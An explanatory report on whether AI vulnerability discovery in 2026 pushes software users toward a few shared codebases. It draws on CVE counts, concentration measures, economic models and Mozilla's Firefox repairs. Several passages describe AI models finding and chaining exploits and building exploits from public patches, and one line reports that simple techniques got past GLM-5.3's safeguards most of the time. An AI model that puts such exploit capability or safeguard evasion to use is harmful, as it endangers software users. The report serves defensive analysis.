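# Does AI vulnerability discovery push software toward a dangerous monoculture?

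## What is a software monoculture, and what has AI changed about finding flaws?

In a software monoculture, most systems doing a given job run the same code and so share its flaws. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of a single plant variety. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread across the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet. The astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote the following year that it could infect only computers running Berkeley Unix. It infected a couple of thousand machines, and by Stoll's account it would have disabled all fifty thousand on the network if they had all run that system.

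Sharing code also has advantages. When many people use one program, more of them notice its flaws, its owner can spread the cost of repair across all of them, and a single fix protects everybody. AI has made these advantages more important, because during 2026 AI models began to find security flaws faster than many software projects could repair them. Users may respond by moving to the few codebases (bodies of source code behind one or more products) whose owners can afford constant checking and repair. Each user might then be safer, but they would all depend on the same few codebases.

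### From a flaw to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not permit, such as reading private files or taking over a machine. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work, because the attacker has to reach the faulty code, get past other protections and often combine several flaws that would each achieve little alone.

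Repairing a flaw involves more people than finding it. The finder may be an employee of the software's maker, an outside researcher or, increasingly, someone running an AI model. A flaw is called a zero-day if someone knows about it before the software's maker has a fix available. A well-meaning finder reports it privately to the maintainer, the person or team responsible for reviewing, repairing and releasing the software. Commercial products usually have a paid team, while open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, may have a few volunteers. The maintainer confirms that the flaw is real, judges how serious it is, writes a patch (a change that repairs it), then tests and releases the patch. Zemlin (2026), who runs the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects, called open-source security "historically" a "thankless task" in *Introducing Project Glasswing*.

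Then someone has to install the update. A phone may do this overnight, while a hospital or a power company may have to test the update and schedule a shutdown first. Dependencies add a further step. A dependency is software, often an open-source library, that another program includes and relies on. After the library's maintainer releases a patch, the maker of each product that contains the library has to adopt the new version and ship its own update.

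Finders usually give maintainers a deadline, after which they publish the flaw whether or not a patch exists. This puts pressure on slow maintainers and lets users protect themselves. Ninety days was long a common deadline. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the AI company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for all others, starting with reports made on or after 1 January 2027. Anthropic will keep its seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using and negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. The company reasons that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by someone else running another model, so a private report may not stay private for three months.

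Publishing a patch creates a risk for anyone who has not yet installed it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. AI has made that comparison cheap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese AI model that anyone can download, worked from Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. It produced working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

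### Where the sharing occurs

Whether a group of systems is a monoculture depends on the layer examined. People can choose among the web browsers Chrome, Edge, Opera, Firefox and Safari, but the first three share a browser engine, the part that interprets and displays pages. A flaw in that engine can therefore affect customers of three companies.

Shared libraries are harder to see. FFmpeg, an open-source library that encodes and decodes video, is part of a vast number of programs. Two video editors from rival firms can differ in price, design and nearly all their code but both contain FFmpeg, so a customer who switches between them for the sake of diversity still depends on it. The same is true of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, and of the programming language Java. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a New York Times report that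 about 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies use Java. Those companies are competitors or work in unrelated industries, and few of their customers would think they have anything in common.

The outermost layer is the supplier. One company may host, manage or update many products that share little code, so a mistake or break-in at that company can reach all of them.

### A measure of concentration

Concentration is the degree to which use is gathered in a few codebases. A simple measure is the sum of the squared shares:

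H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each s is the fraction of systems that run one codebase. Four codebases with a quarter of the systems each give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. One codebase with 85% and three with 5% each give 0.85² + 3 × 0.05² = 0.73. Both markets have four codebases, but the second is nearly three times as concentrated. Economists use the same sum, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to judge competition between firms.

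H is also the chance that two systems picked at random run the same codebase, in which case an exploit written for one may work on the other. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equally popular codebases that would produce the same concentration, which is four in the even market and about 1.4 in the lopsided one.

H depends on which layer of software is measured. Suppose four products each have a quarter of the market, three contain the same video library, and the fourth contains a different one. H is 0.25 for the products, but for the libraries it is 0.75² + 0.25², or about 0.63. Any claim that software is or isn't becoming more concentrated therefore has to specify the layer. H also gives a games console the same weight as a computer that controls a power station, and it doesn't measure how often each codebase has serious flaws or how quickly its users install patches.

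### What changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security, just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in a line of FFmpeg's code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. Such tools feed a program huge numbers of inputs and watch for crashes, so they can run a faulty line many times without creating the conditions that make it fail. A model that can read the code can also reason about what those conditions are. In the Linux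 kernel, Mythos Preview combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

Anthropic gave access to the model to members of a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than to the public, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. It wrote that progress was once limited by how fast people could find flaws, but was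 now limited by how fast they could verify, disclose and patch them. Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

The head start lasted about half a year. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models "have now arrived". Their example was GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can also build complete exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but independent measurements also show a short gap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that two downloadable models slightly older than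 GLM-5.3 performed about as well on security tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders have the downloadable models too, and since October qualifying security professionals have been able to apply to use Anthropic's strongest models with fewer restrictions.

Disclosed vulnerabilities are usually counted in CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which are entries in a public catalogue. An authorised organisation, often the product's own maker, creates an entry for each flaw. Hendrix and Faler note that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, already more than twice the total for 2025. The totals below are summed from the monthly counts in *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a tracker from the research group Epoch AI.

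| Year | CVEs published | High or critical severity | Share high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 39,718 | 17,567 | 44% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | 19,605 | 41% |
| 2026, to 5 December | 109,348 | 54,696 | 50% |

The total grew by about a fifth from 2024 to 2025 and then more than doubled. Most of the increase came late in 2026, with monthly new entries rising from 4,275 in January to 17,223 in November.

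### What the counts leave out

Some of the growth has little to do with AI. The CVE programme has allowed more organisations to issue entries, which raises the total by itself, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of attacks. The Linux project began issuing its own entries in February 2024 and has created thousands of them for routine bug fixes. To exclude noise from less reputable sources, Epoch AI (2026) counted only high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 major companies and open-source projects. These organisations published around 2,500 in July, about five times their monthly record before Mythos Preview, so careless newcomers did not cause the surge. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains part of the rise, and that greater interest in looking for bugs may explain some of the rest.

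It is harder to say how much of it came from Glasswing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) could trace only 442 of the year's CVEs to Anthropic by early November, about 0.5% of the total. That figure is a useful check on the publicity around a single model, but it probably understates the programme's effect. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products never appear in Anthropic's public ledger. Many of the flaws Anthropic has found in open-source code are also still private, and maintainers have confirmed fixes for only a small share of them.

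A bigger difficulty is that some disclosed flaws matter far more than others. The standard severity score runs from 0 to 10, with 7.0 to 8.9 counting as high and 9.0 or above as critical. It reflects factors such as how complicated an attack would be and what access the attacker would need first, but not how many people run the software. A critical flaw in an abandoned hobby project therefore adds as much to the total as one in Java. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, makes a similar complaint about updates that fix up to a thousand bugs at once, since defenders can learn little from the number alone about which bugs an attacker could use.

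Attackers exploit very few of the flaws that are published. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's threat researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds, which is a serious increase, but the total is still tiny beside the tens of thousands of flaws published over the same period. The researchers attributed the rise more to attackers quickly developing exploits for dangerous known flaws than to a surge in new zero-days. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, they also found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely, so the new findings are not trivial.

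### Two separate claims

None of these figures shows whether anyone has changed the software they use, or whether such a change would be dangerous. The question in the title combines these two claims, which need different evidence.

One is *pressure toward concentration*, meaning that AI-driven discovery moves users to fewer codebases. For this to happen, owners of popular software must be able to find and fix flaws more thoroughly than owners of less popular software, and users must notice the difference, care about it and be able to switch. The evidence would be a rise in H at some layer, caused at least partly by security. Large owners can make repairs at scale, as Microsoft did when it fixed a record 622 flaws in its July monthly release. But cheap or free AI tools could also help small projects keep up, which is why Zemlin argued that maintainers must get them at no cost.

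The other is *danger from concentration*, the claim that gathering users in fewer codebases raises the risk of very large simultaneous failures. Security researchers call a failure correlated when many systems fail together because they share a cause. The risk becomes systemic when such a failure could spread beyond its first victims and disrupt a whole sector or economy. Testing this claim requires evidence about the worst events as well as the average ones. A dominant codebase with an excellent repair team might suffer fewer break-ins each year than the four codebases it replaced, but still allow a single failure larger than any of them could have caused.

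Either claim could be true without the other. Users might move to a few codebases whose owners repair them so well that even the largest failures become rarer. AI could also make a large failure more likely without anyone switching products, by giving attackers an easy way to find flaws in libraries that nearly everyone already shares.

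## Why might AI auditing favour codebases with many users?

An AI audit, in which a model searches a program's code for vulnerabilities, costs roughly the same however many people use the program, because the price depends on how much code the model reads and how long it searches. If an audit costs $125,000, that is 1.25 cents per user for a program with 10 million users and $12.50 per user for a program with 10,000.

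The same is true of writing a patch. Installing it on more machines costs more, but the users bear most of that cost.

The argument for concentration is that auditing and popularity reinforce each other. An owner with many users can afford more auditing, so its program ends up with fewer flaws than its rivals. Users notice and switch to it, which spreads the cost of the next audit over more users. This works only if extra spending finds extra flaws, users can recognise the safer program, and somebody is willing to pay.

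### Does more spending find more flaws?

In April 2026 the technology writer Drew Breunig argued in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that security had become a spending contest. To protect a system, its owner has to spend more tokens looking for exploits than attackers will. (Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies charge for the use of a language model.) The title compares this to proof of work, the scheme behind some cryptocurrencies, in which computers race to solve a puzzle and whoever buys the most computation wins most often. Breunig expects software teams to add a "hardening" stage after writing and reviewing their code, in which AI models search for exploits until the budget runs out.

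Breunig based this on a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI gave no dollar cost, but Breunig put it at $12,500 per attempt, or $125 per million tokens, and $125,000 for all ten attempts.

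Breunig saw no sign of diminishing returns in the results. AISI said only that the models kept making progress as their token budgets grew, which could also be true if each extra million tokens achieved less than the last.

A bigger problem for the argument is that AISI tested a network attack, not a code audit. The model had to move from machine to machine through a network with no active defenders, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. An auditor searches one codebase for undiscovered flaws. More tokens may help with both jobs, but the cost of one is a poor guide to the cost of the other, so the $125,000 only illustrates what an audit might cost.

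Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, replied that proof of work is the wrong comparison. Enough computation will always solve a cryptocurrency puzzle, but code has a limited number of meaningfully different paths, so a model that searches it repeatedly will eventually retrace paths it has already explored. After that, the model's understanding of the code limits what it can find.

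Sanfilippo's example is the old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found. The flaw requires the combination of a missing check, a number that overflows its allotted space, and a branch of code that runs when it shouldn't. In Sanfilippo's informal trials, weak models sometimes flagged the missing check or the overflow but didn't identify how the pieces combined. Somewhat stronger models were less likely to report anything, because they made fewer false guesses but still couldn't find the real problem. Sanfilippo concluded that better models, and earlier access to them, will matter more than spending.

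Later AISI results fit parts of both arguments. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, older models such as GPT-4o stopped improving early in the simulated attack, while the newest ones improved sharply beyond a million tokens. Extra spending therefore helped mainly with models that were good enough to use it. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as a month earlier.

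The disagreement matters for small projects. If Breunig is right, the richest owner can always stay ahead by searching for longer. But if Sanfilippo is right, spending more on any given model stops helping at some point, and a small project that can raise that much money may do as well as a large one. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind the free web-certificate service Let's Encrypt, also treats the number of flaws in a program as finite. It guesses that projects with the means and motivation could remove perhaps 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026, but expects the vast majority of projects that lack either to be extremely vulnerable. These projects may lack tokens, enough developer time, or a quick way to get updates to their users.

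### Why a growing market may not gain more firms

High fixed costs don't always lead to concentration. If it costs each firm $1 million to enter a market, a market ten times larger may support about ten times as many firms. The UCLA Anderson Review describes research on 31 chemical products in which Marvin Lieberman found that firms' unrecoverable costs were too small relative to the market to leave only a few producers. He did find high concentration in some services with heavy capital costs, such as rail and electricity distribution.

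The economist John Sutton (1991), in *Sunk costs and market structure*, explained why some markets stay concentrated even as they grow. His theory concerns *endogenous sunk costs*, such as advertising and research. They are sunk because a firm can't recover them, and endogenous because firms choose how much to spend as they compete. When customers value what this spending buys, a larger market gives the leading firms a reason to spend more, so the cost of keeping up with them rises as the market grows.

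Berry and Waldfogel (2002), in *Product Quality and Market Size*, set out the reasoning with a simple expression for a firm's profit:

profit = M × V − F

M is the size of the market. V is the firm's profit per potential customer before fixed costs, which depends on the quality of its own and its rivals' products. F is the fixed cost of achieving that quality. Suppose an improvement adds 10 cents to V and $500,000 to F. In a market of 1 million people, it brings in $100,000 and isn't worth making. In a market of 10 million, it brings in $1 million, so the firm goes ahead. If the better product costs little more per copy to make, the firm can also match or undercut its rivals' prices. The rivals then lose customers, and the largest product keeps at least some minimum share however big the market becomes.

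Berry and Waldfogel compared newspapers with restaurants in American urban areas. Better reporters and editors cost a newspaper the same whether it has ten thousand readers or a million, while a better restaurant has to spend more on every meal. The average area had about 3 daily newspapers and 472 restaurants. The sum of squared market shares averaged 0.69 for newspapers and 0.016 for restaurants. In the 2003 version of their paper, they reported that larger cities had better newspapers, but that the newspaper market did not fragment as it grew. Larger cities had a wider range of restaurants, each with a small share.

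Software is more like newspapers. An extra copy costs almost nothing, while audits and skilled maintainers are mostly fixed costs. Cheaper AI audits wouldn't necessarily help small owners catch up, because leading owners could use the savings to search more thoroughly for vulnerabilities. If users reward them for it, Sutton's theory predicts that a few codebases will keep large shares even as the number of users grows.

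Two things could weaken this effect. First, people want different things from software, just as New York's readers support tabloids, broadsheets and many suburban papers. A specialised accounting program can survive beside a much larger competitor because it does a different job. Second, firms can share what they have paid for. Anderson and Sheldon (2011), in *Endogenous R&D Investment and Market Structure*, adapted Sutton's model to agricultural biotechnology companies that license technology to one another. Licensing made the industry less concentrated than Sutton's model predicts, though it still did not approach perfect competition. Open-source libraries have a similar effect in software because many small firms can build products on one well-audited component. This gives users more products to choose from, but concentrates those products on the same library.

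### Can buyers tell which software is secure?

Sutton's argument works only if customers can recognise quality and are willing to pay for it. A newspaper reader can judge the articles, but someone buying software usually can't see how carefully its maker has audited the code. Buyers who can't tell well-audited software from poorly audited software will choose on price and features, so a careful maker may never recover the cost of its audits.

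Even the contents of a product can be hard to establish. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has asked software suppliers to list every component in their products, including borrowed code. Two researchers told American Banker that today's tools can't produce such a list (Pape 2026, *Bank tech vendors need to start writing nutrition labels*). The number of fixes is also hard to interpret. Microsoft's September 2026 update fixed more than 900 vulnerabilities (Alspach 2026, *Accenture Cyber Exec*). A buyer could take that as evidence of badly written code or of very thorough auditing.

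AI may make security easier to observe. ISRG expects users to identify and abandon neglected software sooner, because attackers will exploit it faster and more often. That signal is crude because it comes only after someone has been attacked. Buyers with strong models can also look for flaws themselves. ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*, a Reuters story from May, describes banks using Mythos to find vulnerabilities in both proprietary and open-source code. A bank that can examine a supplier's software this way has much better information than one that relies on the supplier's assurances.

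Large buyers were already pressing suppliers to improve security. In April 2025, JPMorganChase's security chief, Patrick Opet (2025), told suppliers in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* to put security ahead of rushing out new features. Suppliers have good reason to listen to a customer of that size. Someone choosing a photo app lacks a bank's information and bargaining power, so Sutton's condition is more likely to hold for large institutions than for ordinary consumers.

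But even well-informed buyers don't always put security first. Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, surveyed 1,300 cybersecurity leaders, as The IT Nerd (2026) reported in *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched*. Of those at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 66% said their organisations knowingly leave serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes, compared with 27% at companies with revenue under $250 million. Large companies blamed disruption to their operations and competing revenue priorities, while small ones more often had trouble testing patches. Large companies may also know about more of their flaws. Still, the survey gives reason not to assume that the richest organisations will make the fastest repairs.

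### Who pays to audit a shared library?

Cost per user is useful only if someone can collect the money from users. Most open-source libraries are free, so an audit depends on volunteers, donors or companies that rely on the code. Each company can hope that another will pay, which economists call free riding.

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, studied this problem with a model in which several people can work to make a system reliable. In one version, reliability depends on their total effort, which is a reasonable description of companies auditing the same library. Each person's expected payoff is:

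P(total effort) × v − c × own effort

P is the probability that the system works, v is what a working system is worth to a given person, and c is that person's cost per unit of effort. Each person considers only their own benefit, so the person with the highest v/c ends up doing all the work.

An invented example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose attackers are certain to break a library unless someone audits it, and each $50,000 round of auditing halves the remaining chance of a break-in. A hundred companies use the library, and a break-in would cost each of them $1 million. One company acting alone will pay for four rounds, which lower the chance to 6.25%. A fifth round would cut its expected loss by only $31,250, so the company stops at four. The other 99 companies pay nothing.

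Together the hundred companies have $100 million at stake. If they shared the bill, they would pay for ten rounds and bring the chance down to about 0.1%. The six extra rounds would cost $300,000 and save them about $6.2 million in expected losses.

Nobody will pay for a fifth round even if another 900 identical companies start using the library. In Varian's model, too, adding identical users doesn't increase their total effort. It rises only if the new users include someone who has more to lose or can do the work more cheaply. In the example, a company with $10 million at stake would pay for seven rounds. Popular libraries will tend to be better audited mainly because they are more likely to have such a user.

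Breunig and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) emphasise in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that when one company spends tokens on securing an open-source library, every user of the library benefits. Willison sees this as an answer to the idea that developers will use AI to write their own replacements for libraries, since a private replacement gets only the auditing its owner pays for. Varian's model is consistent with this, but it also explains why companies may spend far less on securing the library than would be best for them as a group.

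In another version of the model, reliability depends on whoever makes the least effort. This version better fits a product with many dependencies, where one neglected library can expose the whole product. Each additional dependency raises the chance of including a neglected one. A developer could respond by using fewer libraries and choosing ones with well-funded maintainers, which would push use toward popular libraries.

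### Attackers also prefer popular targets

An exploit for a widely used program gives an attacker more possible victims for the same work. Breunig acknowledges that attackers therefore have reason to spend more on popular open-source packages, but offers no data on how much more.

Varian also analysed a contest between a defender and an attacker. The outcome depends on the ratio of each side's cost per unit of effort to what it stands to gain, which for the defender is the value of keeping the system working. If the defender's ratio is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter the attacker from trying again. If it is higher, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible and the attacker keeps attacking.

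Suppose a program becomes ten times as popular. If the defender's stake and the attacker's potential gain both rise tenfold, their ratio stays the same, so popularity doesn't help the defender. It helps only if the defender's stake grows faster. That stake could easily grow more slowly, because a software company might lose customers after a serious attack but rarely pays for all the harm they suffer.

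Unpopular software has had some protection because attackers had little reason to target it. Cheap exploits reduce that protection. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits cost roughly $1,000 each. At that price, an attack on a program with 10,000 users would break even if it earned ten cents per user. Few attacks reach every user, and the cost would differ for another program, but many small targets could become worth attacking. This may push users toward popular codebases more than any improvement in those codebases does.

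### Unequal access to the strongest models

If Sanfilippo is right that better models matter, whoever gets a new one first has an advantage. Project Glasswing started with the makers of widely used software, which was a sensible way to protect the most people quickly but also gave popular codebases a head start on repairs.

PYMNTS's *Banks Slash Patch Times as Anthropic’s Mythos Exposes Security Gaps* cites a Reuters report that the few large banks with access to Mythos were sharing information with smaller banks without access. A warning about a flaw in a widely used product can help a small bank, but it can't replace a search of the bank's own code.

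Governments can restrict access too. The US government banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and lifted the ban three weeks later, according to Kobie (2026), in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*. A longer ban could put foreign maintainers at a disadvantage regardless of their skill or budget.

Exclusive access is worth less if other models are nearly as good. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes the argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. Downloadable models have been catching up within months. An early user might still keep some advantage because the flaws it repairs stay repaired. A company that gets every new model early can also renew its lead each time. A small project that gets the same model later can find many of the same flaws, provided attackers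 haven't found them first.

### Will buyers cut the number of suppliers?

Buyers also have to deal with all the flaws that AI finds. Kobie reported that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to work on repairs alongside 3,000 of its own staff. The contractors arrived in the second quarter of 2026 (Faridi, 2026, *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*). The Chinese trade publication CBINEWS put the cost at more than $200 million (*美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工*, 2026), but that includes work on anti-money-laundering controls, and the bank's chief executive didn't give separate figures. He expected the cost to fall over time.

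Other banks were under similar pressure. A source in the Reuters story carried by ARY News said Mythos was finding several hundred to thousands of low- to moderate-ranked vulnerabilities. Banks were sometimes patching in days what might previously have taken weeks, and might have to take systems offline more often. *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws* (Wong, 2026) reports that FIS, a large supplier of bank software, has moved to monthly security patches and is more than doubling its investment in cybersecurity.

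This work gives buyers a reason to use fewer suppliers. For each supplier, a bank has to follow security notices, test updates, arrange installation and know whom to call when something breaks. A supplier that offers five products with one update schedule may be easier to manage than five separate companies. This reduces the work only partly, because all five products still need patches. The number of suppliers can also fall without changing H at the code level, since one company's products may share little code.

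Surveys show companies want fewer suppliers of security products, but the trend began before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Tech Newsday's *Security leaders are increasingly consolidating vendors, says Gartner* describes an earlier survey of 418 respondents, whose main complaint was that products from different companies worked badly together. Futurum's *Cybersecurity Buyers Prioritize Integration Over Cost Savings* (2026) found much the same in a survey from the second half of 2025. In March 2026, just before the Mythos announcement, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that consolidation was gaining momentum and that the case for adding specialised suppliers was at its weakest in two years.

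More recent evidence is mixed. IDC's *European CISO priorities in 2026* (2026) lists consolidation of security products among the main influences on European buyers, but it also lists digital sovereignty, the wish to depend less on foreign technology. That could lead some buyers away from the dominant American companies. The consultancy BCG describes pressure to reduce the number of suppliers, while new companies are emerging to deal with risks specific to AI.

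These surveys mostly concern security tools, such as products that detect intruders, rather than operating systems, databases or libraries. None of them shows that buyers dropped suppliers because AI found flaws in their software. The closest evidence is the Reuters story's account of pressure on banks to upgrade ageing technology nearing the end of its support. Some banks may switch to a larger supplier when they upgrade, but installing a newer version of the same product doesn't make the market more concentrated.

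The pressure may also ease. Hendrix and Faler list a November report that Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, saw signs that the surge in AI-prompted patches had peaked. If so, companies that can manage with temporary contractors may avoid the cost of changing suppliers, which often means moving data, retraining staff and rewriting the software that connects to the old product.

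## Can AI help small projects catch up, or make new software cheap enough to add variety?

AI could also make software use less concentrated. Large software owners already had the best security teams before AI, so smaller owners may gain more from the new tools. Josh Aas (2026) makes this case in ISRG's assessment of AI and vulnerabilities. He expects AI to reduce the number of flaws in even the best-defended software, and to let many other projects come much closer to that standard than they could before.

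This is compatible with ISRG's other prediction, that projects without the means or motivation to use AI will be extremely vulnerable. AI could narrow the gap between Firefox and Chrome while leaving a neglected browser much further behind both.

For concentration, it matters more whether mid-sized challengers keep up than whether every hobby project does. Suppose one codebase has 60% of users, a challenger has 30%, and ten tiny codebases have 1% each, so H is 0.45. If the ten tiny codebases disappear and their users join the leader, H rises to 0.58. If the challenger disappears instead and its users do the same, H rises to 0.81.

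Aas uses Firefox as his example of a challenger. He thinks Firefox and Chrome probably introduced flaws at about the same rate, but Chrome had far more resources for finding and fixing them, so Firefox likely had more left. This is an informed guess, because nobody can count undiscovered flaws. But Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has published unusually detailed figures about its work with AI.

### What happened to Firefox

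In February 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla the results of a two-week search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) puts the number of reports at 112. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs, including 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues point out in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (2026) that those 14 equal almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

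Mozilla then built its own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and manages its work. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that audits with older models such as GPT-4 had raised too many false alarms to be practical. With the new harness, a model could write and run a test for each suspected flaw and drop the ones it couldn't reproduce. Mozilla ran many copies at once, each searching a particular file, and added systems to remove duplicates and track repairs. Mozilla began with Opus 4.6 and switched to Mythos Preview when it got access.

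Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Ordinary behavior such as visiting a web page can trigger a high-rated flaw, while a moderate-rated flaw also requires the victim to take unusual steps. One flaw was 15 years old and another was 20.

Few of these flaws would have been enough for an attack alone. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with restricted access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over the browser. Mozilla generally assumes that any high-rated flaw might be exploitable, and spends its time on repairs instead of building exploits to check.

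Mozilla had typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. The number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, then to 423 in April:

| Source of the bugs fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
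| Older methods, such as automated testing | about 37 |

Mozilla says the last three each account for roughly a third of 111 bugs. Although these figures are approximate, the older methods seem to have found at least as many bugs as Mozilla used to fix in a month, so AI added to the existing work rather than replacing it.

More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs, while others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla described "long days" over several months and said it had not yet found all the flaws.

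Mozilla moved to a faster release cycle in September, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). This gives attackers less time to build exploits from published fixes, which GLM-5.3 has done.

Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 rated high severity, 52 moderate and 7 low, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). In early November, OpenAI announced that its new security model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high. The model also showed that 30 known flaws were more serious than previously thought, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Mozilla reportedly credited OpenAI in its notes on Firefox 159, so some of the 81 flaws are probably among the 167.

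### Has Firefox caught up with Chrome?

A Chrome update from about the same time as Firefox 159 fixed 52 vulnerabilities, four of them critical, according to a Security NEXT headline. That is less than a third of the Firefox total, but it doesn't show that Chrome is safer, because the two companies may count differently. Software makers don't have to create CVE entries for flaws they find themselves, and Mozilla notes that some browser makers never do.

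Mozilla changed how it assigns CVEs during the year. In Firefox 150, it grouped 316 internally found bugs under three CVEs. Braun and Kerschbaumer explain that it now publishes a separate entry for each memory-safety flaw it finds. A similar batch today could add hundreds of CVEs to Firefox's total without the browser being any less safe.

AI has found serious flaws in Chrome too. OpenAI's researchers used an earlier model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find two in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). An attacker could have combined them to escape the sandbox. Google has fixed the problem.

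Firefox has far fewer old flaws than it would have had without AI. These figures don't show whether it has narrowed the security gap with Chrome, because Google has been fixing Chrome's flaws at the same time. A fair test would be to have the same model search both browsers on the same budget and compare how many serious flaws it finds in each.

### Could a two-person project do the same?

Mozilla is small compared with Google, but it already had a security team, testing systems and a way to update millions of browsers. A two-person project may have none of these, though it can now search for flaws cheaply.

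Some of the best evidence comes from Niels Provos, the programmer who in 1998 introduced the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview later found. APNIC (2026), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, published his account of looking for the same flaw with models anyone could use. He wrote a free harness called IronCurtain, in which one AI agent reads a log of the investigation and decides which specialised agent works next. Other agents analyse the code, suggest possible flaws, build tests and check the results. Each must choose from a fixed set of verdicts, so a model can't end the search by vaguely saying that the code looks fine.

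Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the OpenBSD flaw by reading the code but didn't demonstrate it. Provos then guided Opus 4.6 until it could reliably crash the system. This was easier than the original discovery, because Provos knew which code contained a flaw. More impressively, the improved harness later found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. It found one of them, an 18-year-old flaw in an important library, using GLM 5.1, a downloadable model older than GLM-5.3.

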